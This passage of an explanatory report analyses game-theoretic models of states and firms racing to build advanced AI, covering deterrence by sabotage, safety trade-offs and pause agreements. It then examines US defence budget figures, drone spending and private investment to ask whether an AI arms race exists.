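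The United States might also not believe China's threats. Delaney points out that China has issued many "final warnings" with little result. China could prove that it was serious by starting with small attacks and gradually escalating, but this brings back Lindsay's problem with secret capabilities. If China shows that it can break into an American training system, the Americans will fix the vulnerability. If it sabotages the training secretly, it can delay the project, but it can't deter the Americans unless they know about the sabotage. They may blame an ordinary fault and try again.

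Better security could make deterrence more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, favours deterrence but warns that AI-driven surveillance may make covert sabotage less and less feasible. If projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes.

This creates a conflict within *Superintelligence Strategy*, which recommends that AI companies protect their models from terrorists, even though MAIM works only if rival states can still get in. Some level of security may stop a terrorist group but not a major intelligence agency, though a company would find it hard to aim for that level, which would change as hacking tools improved. The paper also suggests building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and using AI to inspect projects without revealing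 their secrets. Inspections look more promising than deliberately weak security because they would help a state detect a dangerous project without exposing it to thieves.

Sabotage might still help keep the peace if it only slowed the leader down. In the earlier example, a laggard whose chance of winning was about to fall from 50% to 20% in one step had good reason to attack. If sabotage spread the same fall evenly over four steps, the leader could offer enough at each step to prevent a war, as long as the sabotage itself had not started one.

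## Why would states race for advanced AI, and when would they stop?

A state that fears a rival's AI project can sabotage it or try to finish first. In the ratio contest, each extra missile slightly improves a state's odds, and the side with fewer missiles still has a chance. In a technology race, by contrast, the first to finish takes the prize, so a state that finishes a month late may get nothing for years of work. A state that buys too many missiles wastes money, but one that rushes an AI system past its safety tests may lose control of the system, which could harm its rival as much as itself.

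*Against racing to AGI* points out that a race needs a finish line, so there is no such thing as a GDP race. For AI, the finish line is usually AGI or superintelligence. In 2024, a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Rendall and colleagues cite this recommendation and Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Hendrycks and colleagues think states compete this way out of insecurity more than ambition, since no higher authority protects them from a stronger rival.

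### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the first formal model of how a race could make AI itself more dangerous. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

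A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so when e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster. Enmity is the only part of the model that could represent military rivalry. The teams choose their safety levels once, at the same time.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ. Winning is worth se more than letting another team win, so the gain is xse/μ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is x/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives:

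s = μ/(en)

If this exceeds 1, the teams choose full safety. When e = 1 and μ = 1.5, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%. With five teams, it is 70%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With two teams and μ = 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
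|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% |
| Only its own | 50% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 30% |

Lower enmity between teams always makes the race safer. When teams know their own or each other's capabilities, the race becomes more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak will take safety risks to have any chance of winning, and a team that knows its rival is close behind will take them to stay ahead.

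Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous when it does. Above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

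### When is racing the best choice?

Two invented examples show how much the decision to race can depend on the risk of disaster. Two states each decide once whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 40. If only one races, it wins a prize of 100 unless there is a disaster, and the other gets nothing. If both race, each has an equal chance of the prize. Each state loses 200 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it.

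Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% if one state races and 20% if both do. A state that races alone expects 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70. If both race, each expects 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 200 = 0. A state that holds back while the other races cannot win the prize but still faces the risk, so it expects −20.

| Payoff to a state | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 40 | −20 |
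| It races | 70 | 0 |

The two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better for each state whatever its rival does, so both race and get 0, although they could have had 40 each.

Now suppose the risks are 30% and 35%:

| Payoff to a state | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 40 | −60 |
| It races | 10 | −37.5 |

A state that expects its rival to hold back should now do the same, because holding back yields 40 and racing yields 10. If it expects its rival to race, it should race too, because joining in adds only 5 percentage points to the existing danger. Holding back is the better choice if the state thinks its rival is more than 43% likely to hold back.

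The risk that a second state adds by racing matters as much as the total risk. If joining the race raised the risk from 30% to 45%, the second state would do better to hold back, even if its rival were certain to race.

People who defend racing often say that "if we don't build it, then they will". That is a good reason to race in the first table, but only sometimes in the second. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, disputes the usual reading and lets readers enter their own estimates of the risk.

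### A dilemma of trust

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence resembles the second table, which they call a trust dilemma. The players, mainly the United States and China, are states that put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. But they argue that anything so powerful would also be very dangerous to that state, because a rival would have a reason to attack the project, the state could lose control of a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces, and the few people in charge could use it to overthrow their own government.

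This last danger reduces the value of winning. If the prize in the first table is worth only 60 because the winner may lose its own democracy, racing alone yields 34, which is less than the 40 from joint restraint. If both race, each expects −16, which is still better than the −20 from holding back alone. This changes the game from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma, even though the risk of disaster is the same.

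In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. The numbers are only illustrative, but a low threshold like this is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could survive with far from perfect verification. The worse a race would be compared with joint restraint, the less certain each state needs to be that its rival will hold back.

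A state that cares only about survival may still build superintelligence if it lacks this trust. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. If inspections cut its estimate of the chance that China will build one to 5%, it would hold back.

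Arms agreements often fail because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also reveal other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this rules out a treaty on military AI in general, since armies and companies use the same software in so many places. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence, because a project to build it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and nobody's economy depends on it yet. They admit that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make such a project harder to spot.

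### When a bigger disaster does not deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. It also models two states, but they are already racing, and each must decide whether to deploy its AGI or let its rival deploy first. The winner takes everything, including military and economic control over the loser.

The symbols are the same as in the paper's formula for a nuclear first strike, but π is now the chance that the AGI stays under control. V is the value of winning, D is the cost of a disaster to each state, and I is the cost of deployment. The two payoffs are:

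Going first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Letting the rival go first: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a state compares them. A state deploys if V is greater than I/π, however large D is.

With I = 10 and π = 0.8, a state deploys once winning is worth more than 12.5. If D = 200, deployment has a positive expected value only when winning is worth more than 62.5. In the range between 12.5 and 62.5, which the paper calls the suicide region, a state deploys even though it expects a net loss. If D rises to 1,000, the upper limit rises to 262.5 but the lower one stays at 12.5, so a worse disaster enlarges the region without slowing the race.

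The upper limit comes from the same formula that the paper uses for a nuclear first strike, but the payoff from waiting is different. A state that does not attack in a nuclear standoff keeps the peace and gets 0, while a state that waits in the AGI race still suffers if its rival's system goes wrong.

The result therefore depends on the rival being certain to deploy. If there is only a 50% chance that it will, the expected loss from waiting is halved. A state then deploys only if winning is worth more than 37.5 when D = 200, or 137.5 when D = 1,000, so the size of the disaster matters again. The paper defends its assumption on the grounds that, once a race has begun, each side assumes the other will accelerate. It contrasts this with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose before the race begins and restraint can be stable if the disaster is bad enough.

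States may race even harder if each trusts only its own engineers. Suppose a state thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of staying under control and its rival's has a 70% chance. With D = 200, its expected loss is 60 if the rival goes first and 50 if it goes first itself (40 in expected damage plus 10 for deployment). It would therefore deploy an AGI that was otherwise worth nothing to it, to stop its rival from deploying one it considers less safe. Both states may reason this way, but at least one of them must be wrong about whose AGI is safer.

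The paper also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because winning will still be worth everything. But its formula suggests they might slow it a little. A warning that cut each side's estimate of π from 80% to 40% would raise the value at which a state deploys from 12.5 to 25.

One of the paper's remedies is a treaty that gives the loser a share of the prize. With D = 200, a 44% share would remove the suicide region. But a winner that completely dominated its rival could break the treaty, so the commitment problem remains. Sharing the prize would work best where the winner's power was limited, but the race is already less desperate there. The other remedy requires a state to put down a deposit before it deploys, which it loses if it has no independent safety certificate. To remove the region completely, the liability would have to be twice the cost of the disaster to one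 state. By the paper's own account, nobody could pay this for a global catastrophe.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* leaves disaster out of the states' calculations altogether. In its short model of an AI arms race, two economies each have a security utility:

own capability − ψ × rival's capability

In the model, ψ measures rivalry. Safety work slows capability growth, so each economy does as little of it as possible, which the paper calls a prisoner's dilemma. An economy's advantage grows with every improvement, and there is no point at which it wins the race.

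Suppose skipping safety work raises an economy's capability from 10 to 12. This adds 2 to its utility whatever its rival does and whatever the value of ψ, so it would race even without rivalry. If both race, each gets 12 − 12ψ, compared with 10 − 10ψ if both hold back. Racing therefore leaves both worse off if ψ is above 1 and better off if ψ is below 1. In the second case, there is no dilemma unless the danger from skipping safety work is also counted.

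The paper's result depends on the assumption that strategic defeat is immediate while loss of control lies in the future. Some governments may think this way. But if racing also added 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster in which each economy lost 30, the expected loss of 3 would exceed the gain of 2, and both states would hold back.

### How bad would a disaster have to be?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything. Both states lose C in a disaster. The chance of disaster is zero if the winner paused and r if the winner raced, and they set r at 15%.

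Racing makes a state faster, but how much this helps depends on σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Let q be the state's chance of losing if both choose the same policy. Pausing is then its best reply to a rival that pauses if:

C ≥ (W/r)(1 − e^(−r/σ))q − 1

It is the best reply to a rival that races if:

C ≥ ((1 − r)W/r)(e^(r/σ) − 1)q − 1

For two equally capable states, q is one half, and the formulas give these thresholds:

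| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | C needed for a joint pause to be stable | C needed for a state to pause alone |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, a joint pause can last if a disaster would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states face a trust dilemma, in which each wants to pause only if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Greater uncertainty (a higher σ) makes a pause easier to sustain because racing gives a state less of an advantage. Against a rival that pauses, racing raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82% when σ is 0.1, but only to 68% when σ is 0.2.

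When one state is ahead, it can end up pausing while the other races. Suppose W = 1, σ = 0.1, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both states chose the same policy. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion. A moratorium that suits the leader may therefore need to offer the laggard something extra.

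The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys. Roussel and colleagues put typical median forecasts of human extinction at around 5%, but in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad. If racing carried a 5% risk, the thresholds in the first row would change from 1.6 to 2.9 and from 8.9 to 5.2. Joint restraint would be harder because the danger is smaller, but pausing alone would be easier because, in this model, a state that takes less risk also gains less speed.

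The thresholds are low partly because states lose little by pausing. Two equal states that pause each still have an even chance of winning a perfectly safe superintelligence, only later. If a longer ban were worth only half as much to each state, a joint pause would require C to be at least 3.6 in the first case, instead of 1.6.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried about losing control. They point to the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, the safety institutes that followed, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is decent evidence that people's estimates of C have risen. But in the model, governments weigh C against the value of winning, and they may have raised their estimates of both.

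### Slowing down together

Rivals can watch each other, slow down for a while and speed up again, which a model with a single choice between racing and stopping leaves out. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the path to AGI as a series of games between the United States and China. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets the players change speed at any moment.

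Fudenberg and Koh's question comes from a September 2026 proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow AI development so that safety research can catch up. The leaders of several rival companies soon supported it. The model therefore has two profit-maximising firms as its players, although Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. AI has no military value in the model. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does, and neither ever wins outright.

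Safety research advances at a steady speed g, where 1 is the top speed of AI development. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety does. If α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and the yearly risk is constant, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

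- below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing in equilibrium
- between that and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria
- above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not

If α is 20% a year, β is 10%, and safety research moves at half of AI's top speed, the cutoffs are risks of 5% and 10% a year. Each firm's profits grow 5 percentage points a year faster if both race than if both pace, which isn't worth a yearly risk above 5%. But a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up 10 percentage points of growth, so it slows down alone only if the yearly risk is above 10%. If safety research moved at 80% of AI's top speed, the cutoffs would fall to 2% and 4%. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because firms give up less growth by slowing down to match it.

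Firms can get so far ahead of safety that they will no longer choose to pause. With a yearly risk of 7%, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 15%, two tied firms that are ahead of safety will pause if safety can catch up within about 20 months. If it would take longer, they keep racing, because the pause would cost them too much profit and they would still face the risk during it.

Secrecy can also break the agreement. A firm may develop a model internally for months before its rival finds out, and by then the firm has a lead that retaliation can't remove. In the same example, pacing survives a detection delay of up to about 4.7 years, or only about one year if the yearly risk is 5.5%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten the delay. States would probably find this harder to accept than firms would, since an evaluator inside a military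 project would learn its secrets.

A disaster in this model costs the firms only their future profits. A government that also cared about its citizens' lives would accept less risk, and pacing would be easier to sustain. But a government might believe that a large enough lead would give it lasting control over its rival, a reward the model does not include.

In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), a firm that stops cannot restart. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, neither has a reason to stop first, and in some equilibria both race until disaster is certain. The outcome also depends on trust, meaning how strongly each firm believes its rival is rational. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, the firms may stop immediately or never. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

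Information about a rival makes the race safer in these two models but more dangerous in *Racing to the precipice*. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use the information only to decide how much to skimp on safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that speeds up, which gives both a reason to go slowly. States can respond to each other over years, so the later models are more realistic for most of a race. Near the end, however, there may be no time to respond, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that a state which sees its rival about to finish may deploy an unsafe system first. Inspections could therefore keep a race slow for years and still trigger a rush to deploy at the end.

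### Would the winner stay ahead?

Except for the two models by Fudenberg and Koh and the one in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, all these models of rival states assume that the winner could gain a large and lasting advantage, and the gloomiest results depend on that possibility. Suppose instead that the loser in the first payoff table can catch up, so that the winner gets 60 and the loser 40, while the risks stay at 10% and 20%. Racing alone now yields 34, less than the 40 from joint restraint. If the rival races, holding back yields 16 and joining the race yields 0. Each state therefore does better by holding back, whatever its rival does.

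The dilemma returns only if the winner keeps more than about 78 of the 100. Between 67 and 78, each state wants to race if its rival holds back, and to hold back if its rival races. With a split of 70 to 30, for example, a state that races alone gets 43 and the one that holds back gets 7. In this range, each state would try to convince the other that it could not be stopped from racing.

Katzke and Futerman name two conditions for a decisive advantage. Superintelligence would have to improve military power very suddenly, since rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence. Fearon doubts that AI could make a disarming first strike work, which suggests the second condition may not be met.

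The first condition depends on how long a lead is and how fast the technology moves. Rendall and colleagues cite a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. At that rate, a lead of six months would be worth five years of ordinary progress. Five years is a serious advantage in aircraft or missiles, but the leader would still have to build the weapons and train people to use them. If that took three years, a rival six months behind would have its own designs long before the first weapons were ready. A better hacking system, by contrast, could be used the day it was finished.

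Rivals can also steal the technology. Rendall and colleagues cite some analysts who think espionage would make any lead short-lived, and copying a trained model is much quicker than repeating the research behind it. *Against racing to AGI* adds that countries which lose the race could resist the winner together even if none could alone. However, AI that improves its own successors could widen a small lead before rivals had time to copy the technology. AI already does much of the engineering at the leading companies, so this possibility deserves more weight than it did when Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2013.

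Even a state that reached superintelligence far ahead of its rivals might not benefit. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that supporters of racing assume, usually without saying so, that the state that builds AGI will control it. The winner gains most from a sudden leap, but Katzke and Futerman argue that this is also when it is most likely to lose control. The worked examples treat the size of the prize and the risk of losing control as independent. If the risk rose with the prize, the first table would be less plausible than it looks.

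Some states may still race for a small advantage. Suppose a state cares only about the difference between its own payoff and its rival's. With the 60–40 split, racing alone puts it 18 ahead on average, and holding back alone puts it 18 behind. A disaster hurts both equally, so it doesn't change the difference, much as in the suicide region. Such a state races no matter how large the disaster or how small the lead. Few governments are indifferent to their own destruction, but it takes a larger risk to stop one that worries mainly about relative power than one that worries mainly about its own payoff.

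At least until one state wins, leaders' beliefs about each other and about what winning would bring matter more than whether those beliefs are correct. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, the United States may be choosing its strategy on the mistaken assumption that China is racing, and an American crash programme could give China a reason to start.

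## What do budgets and other data show?

If the United States and China were racing to arm, their spending should show it. In 2025, however, their military spending moved in opposite directions, according to SIPRI (2026) in *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2025*:

| | Military spending, 2025 | Change since 2024, after inflation | Change since 2016, after inflation | Defence burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
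| World | $2,887 billion | +2.9% | +41% | 2.5% |
| United States | $954 billion | −7.5% | +11% | 3.1% |
| China (estimate) | $336 billion | +7.4% | +62% | 1.7% |
| Russia (estimate) | $190 billion | +5.9% | +96% | 7.5% |
| Germany | $114 billion | +24% | +118% | 2.3% |

SIPRI counts military aid as spending by the country that gives it. The American total fell mainly because Congress approved no new aid for Ukraine through the Pentagon's budget, so the fall is little evidence of any change in American forces. China's spending has risen for 31 years in a row, but its defence burden was the same in 2025 as in 2016 because spending grew about as fast as the economy.

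These totals don't show AI spending separately. To find it, an economist has to go through budget documents, and the American ones are unusually detailed.

### How much of the American budget is AI?

In October 2025, Scharre said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI makes up about 1% of the US defence budget. He credited that estimate to Bloomberg and said the Defense Department had no good figure of its own. His *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) cited a Bloomberg Government estimate of $5 billion for the 2020 budget year, or 0.7% of the defence budget. The 2020 estimate covered only research and development.

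The Department of War, as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, has since asked for much more. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) gives a total of $1,009 billion for 2026 and a request of $1,450 billion for 2027. The request includes $58.5 billion for AI and for the networks that connect commanders with forces on land, at sea and in the air:

| Item | Request |
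|---|---|
| "AI Arsenal" of data centres and other computing infrastructure | $46.0 billion |
| Adding AI to weapons, software and office work | $6.8 billion |
| Two command and targeting systems, Maven and the Joint Fires Network | $2.3 billion |
| Research on AI methods | $2.2 billion |
| Remainder, not itemised | $1.2 billion |

This is 4% of the request, four times Scharre's figure. Without the AI Arsenal, the total is $12.5 billion, or 0.9%. The department describes the Arsenal as a multi-year investment. If it spread the $46 billion evenly over five years, for example, AI would take about 1.5% of a budget this size each year.

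Scharre told Rodriguez that the Pentagon's real priority was the F-35 fighter, whatever its leaders said about AI. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its spending bill, lists $14 billion for the F-35. The full AI request is about four times that amount, but without the Arsenal it is slightly smaller than the F-35 figure.

Whether Scharre's estimate still holds therefore depends on the Arsenal, which Congress may never fund. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) places it in a $350 billion package outside the annual spending bills. In November 2026, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) described the full request as a long shot. A week later, Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) quoted Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services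 Committee, as saying the package was "not going to happen". The Senate committee's bill moves nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion into the regular budget, where it has to cover munitions, drones, missile defence and other items. If Congress dropped the Arsenal and approved the rest of the AI request, AI's share would return to about 1%.

### Are drones AI?

The department separately requests $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems and $20.6 billion for defences against drones. Adding both to the AI request gives $133 billion, or 9.2% of the total, assuming the three figures don't overlap. Economists can therefore put AI's share of the request between 0.9% and 9.2%, depending on what they count as AI.

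The higher figure includes a lot of spending on things other than AI, since a remotely piloted drone may contain no AI. Most of the drone money is in a $53.6 billion programme called Drone Dominance. Of this, $13.5 billion is for logistics such as leased sites and shipping containers, and $16.9 billion is for buying unmanned systems and encouraging industry to build more. Only $4.5 billion is for the software and testing that would let machines work together.

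Labels also differ between official documents. The overview book lists $20.6 billion for counter-drone systems, two-thirds of it within Drone Dominance. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), a set of slides, lists $20.6 billion for autonomous systems outside Drone Dominance. The totals are almost the same, at $74.6 billion and $74.2 billion, but an economist who took one line from each document could easily count some programmes twice.

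Growth rates are even less reliable. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the budget of one office for autonomous warfare would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in a year. This 240-fold increase mostly reflects how small the office was and how much money the department wants to channel through it.

### Private investment

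Private companies spend far more on AI than armed forces do. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, estimates that the largest American cloud companies spent over $300 billion on data centres and other infrastructure in 2025. This is five times the Pentagon's total AI request for 2027 and almost as much as China spends on its armed forces. The figure excludes investment by smaller companies and companies outside the United States.

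Investment in military technology companies is much smaller. Military technology start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in venture capital between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. Bego puts all private defence investment in 2025 at over $48 billion, but the source she cites is dated August 2025, so it may not cover the whole year. The figure also includes investment unrelated to AI.

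Adding these sums to defence budgets would count some computing capacity twice. When a cloud company builds a data centre and the Pentagon rents part of it, the construction cost appears in the company's accounts and the rent in the Pentagon's.

### Why AI is hard to find in military accounts

Governments keep part of the spending secret. The American request includes $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", with no public detail beyond the aim of speeding up disruptive capabilities. Russia hides much more, with about 79% of its national defence budget classified in 2025, up from 73% a year earlier, according to SIPRI estimates. China publishes no breakdown comparable to the American one.

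AI is also part of larger programmes, so the software that flies a drone may be in the aircraft's budget, and a program that predicts engine failures may be in the maintenance budget. The department says it has been buying "fragmented, disconnected" clusters of processors as the need arose. The AI Arsenal is meant to replace this practice, so some of the Arsenal's $46 billion might be old spending under a new name. The department's accounts are in poor shape generally, and Newsroom America reports that it has just failed its ninth audit.

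Some of the most capable AI that armed forces use is commercial. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform gives the whole department access to models from the leading American companies. The department pays to use these models, but the companies and their investors paid for most of the research. A military can therefore gain a lot from AI while spending little on it, which is one reason a 1% share is weak evidence that AI is unimportant.

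The last difficulty is that AI improves much faster than ordinary price indices can show. On the figures given earlier, the computing performance that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, while algorithms become about seven times as efficient over the same period. A military that spent $10 billion on AI in one year and $10 billion two years later could therefore get about 14 times as much effective compute the second time. If economists corrected only for general inflation, they would record a slight fall in its AI spending.

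### Counting computers instead

Compute is easier to compare across countries than budgets, because data centres are large and use a lot of power, but a comparison can still mislead. Suppose that one country's largest data centre has 7% of the computing capacity of its rival's largest.

At the rate of progress in algorithms that Scharre cites, a gap of 14 to 1 is equivalent to being about two years and eight months behind in algorithms. But this compares only two sites, and the country that seems to be behind might have more of its capacity spread over smaller sites, or rent compute abroad. If both sites are commercial, the comparison also doesn't show how much compute either government could use in a war.

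Scharre told Rodriguez that the US military was at least five years behind commercial AI, and perhaps ten, so it made little difference to the military whether American companies were six or twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A lead in compute is more useful to a military that can adopt new models quickly. GenAI.mil may have shortened the delay, at least for office work.

CEPA, a Washington think tank, warns that there are so many AI statistics, and so little agreement on which ones matter, that people can support any story by choosing carefully among them. This is a fair criticism of a comparison based on a single pair of data centres. CEPA's own review finds mixed results that point to an American lead.

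### Is there an AI arms race?

Scharre's 2021 article begins, "There is no AI arms race." He relies on the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which two or more rivals of roughly equal strength increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of each other and not because of domestic pressures. Wallace considered growth of 4–5% a year after inflation normal, and growth in an arms race to be over 10%, perhaps as high as 25%.

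The United States and China do not meet this standard. From 2016 to 2025, military spending grew by an average of about 1.2% a year in the United States and 5.5% in China. The American budget has since grown much faster, rising 17% in 2026 before inflation, with a 44% rise proposed for 2027. Without the $350 billion package, the 2027 rise would be about 9%. Some of the pressure for more money has little to do with China, since Rogers spoke of a "hole in the defense budget" left by Venezuela and Iran.

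Europe comes closer to an arms race. Russia's military spending has almost doubled since 2016, and in 2025 spending rose by 24% in Germany, 23% in Poland and 20% in Ukraine. But Germany, Poland and Ukraine are responding mainly to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. SIPRI notes that Russia has moved towards large numbers of cheaper weapons, especially drones, which is evidence that new technology has affected what Russia buys, but not that AI caused the build-up.

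Scharre also argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon, and that most private investment in it does not go into arms. He calls the rivalry an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the military that learns to use widely available technology best. CEPA adds that the leading companies are pursuing profit. But Scharre accepts that AI could lead to a looser form of arms race, in which each side automates more of its decisions to keep up with the other's speed. Budgets would be a poor guide to that race, because a military can remove a human approval step at almost no cost.

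American officials say openly that they are in a race. The overview book justifies the AI Arsenal as a way "to win the AI arms race". Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. These statements are good evidence of what American leaders believe, or want Congress to believe, but much weaker evidence about China, especially since they come from a department asking for money.

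Bego considers broader evidence, including growing private investment in defence technology, closer ties between AI companies and armed forces, and governments that want their own AI systems because they fear depending on others. She expects more countries to join the competition. But she also points out that AI companies are seeking government contracts, and that governments may feel pressure to support an overvalued AI market for strategic reasons. Domestic lobbying could then raise military AI spending, as it may have raised military spending in the years before 1914, but such an increase would not be an arms race under Wallace's definition.

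Wallace's test can also miss an AI build-up because it uses total spending. A military can build up its AI within a fixed budget by buying less of something else. Freedberg (2026), in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, reports that in June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was prepared to trade some of the most sophisticated weapons for cheap autonomous ones. Such a trade would leave total spending unchanged, but a rival might still feel threatened.

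Scharre's case has weakened since 2021. The Arsenal alone would cost nine times as much as all the AI research in the estimate he used. But the evidence still shows only that the United States plans to build up quickly, which doesn't establish that the two countries are driving each other's spending. Without comparable Chinese figures, nobody outside the two governments can say whether China is doing the same.

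### What would action and reaction look like?

If China and the United States were reacting to each other's military AI spending, each country's spending would rise after the other's did, by more than its own economic growth and other rivalries would explain.

The order of events matters because both countries may be responding to the same news. Suppose a new kind of model leads each to double its military AI budget from $10 billion to $20 billion in the same year. Their spending would rise together even if each ignored the other. A better test of whether they respond to each other would use a change that directly affected only one side. Congress's decision on the AI Arsenal could be such a change, because it depends partly on domestic arguments about the cost.

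Even then, total spending might not reveal a reaction. Suppose the United States spent the whole $46 billion in one year and China responded with 30 cents for every dollar. That would add $13.8 billion, or about 4%, to China's military budget. Researchers would struggle to tell this response from an ordinary year's growth, because China's spending grew by 7.4% in 2025 and SIPRI has to estimate the total. They would need figures for AI spending itself, or a substitute such as military orders for chips.

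### What drives defence spending?

Walsh, Isomitdinov and Lee (2025), in *Military spending and the fear hypothesis*, test the hypothesis that states spend more on defence when they feel threatened from abroad. They use generative AI to measure the threat to each country, based on how close its potential adversaries are and how much those adversaries spend on their armed forces. They then use several statistical models to estimate how military spending is related to threat. The results are mixed, but they conclude that the evidence as a whole strongly supports the hypothesis and that the effect has grown in recent years.

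The study supports the general idea behind Richardson's model, but its results are too mixed to provide a reliable reaction coefficient. The measure of threat may also be flawed. A language model's training data includes accounts of the wars that followed, so it may rate a country as more threatening than its neighbours thought it was at the time. And because the measure includes adversaries' spending, two countries that both armed in response to a third could seem to be reacting to each other.

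The IMF looks instead for sudden build-ups. It defines a boom as a period in which the defence burden, averaged over two years, rises by at least one percentage point, and finds 215 of them between 1946 and 2024. The average boom lasted 2.7 years. In 103 of the 215 cases, the burden returned to its old level within ten years. The count depends heavily on the definition, and lowering the threshold to half a percentage point raises it to 403.

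The IMF then asked the language model GPT-5 why each of the 116 peacetime booms happened, and checked the answers by hand. It attributed 59 of them to foreign threats or alliances. This probably understates how often rivalry plays a part, because the IMF left out booms whose domestic causes could distort its estimates of the economic effects. Libya's boom of 1969, for example, was partly a response to Israel's victory in 1967, but the IMF excluded it because oil revenue helped to pay for it.

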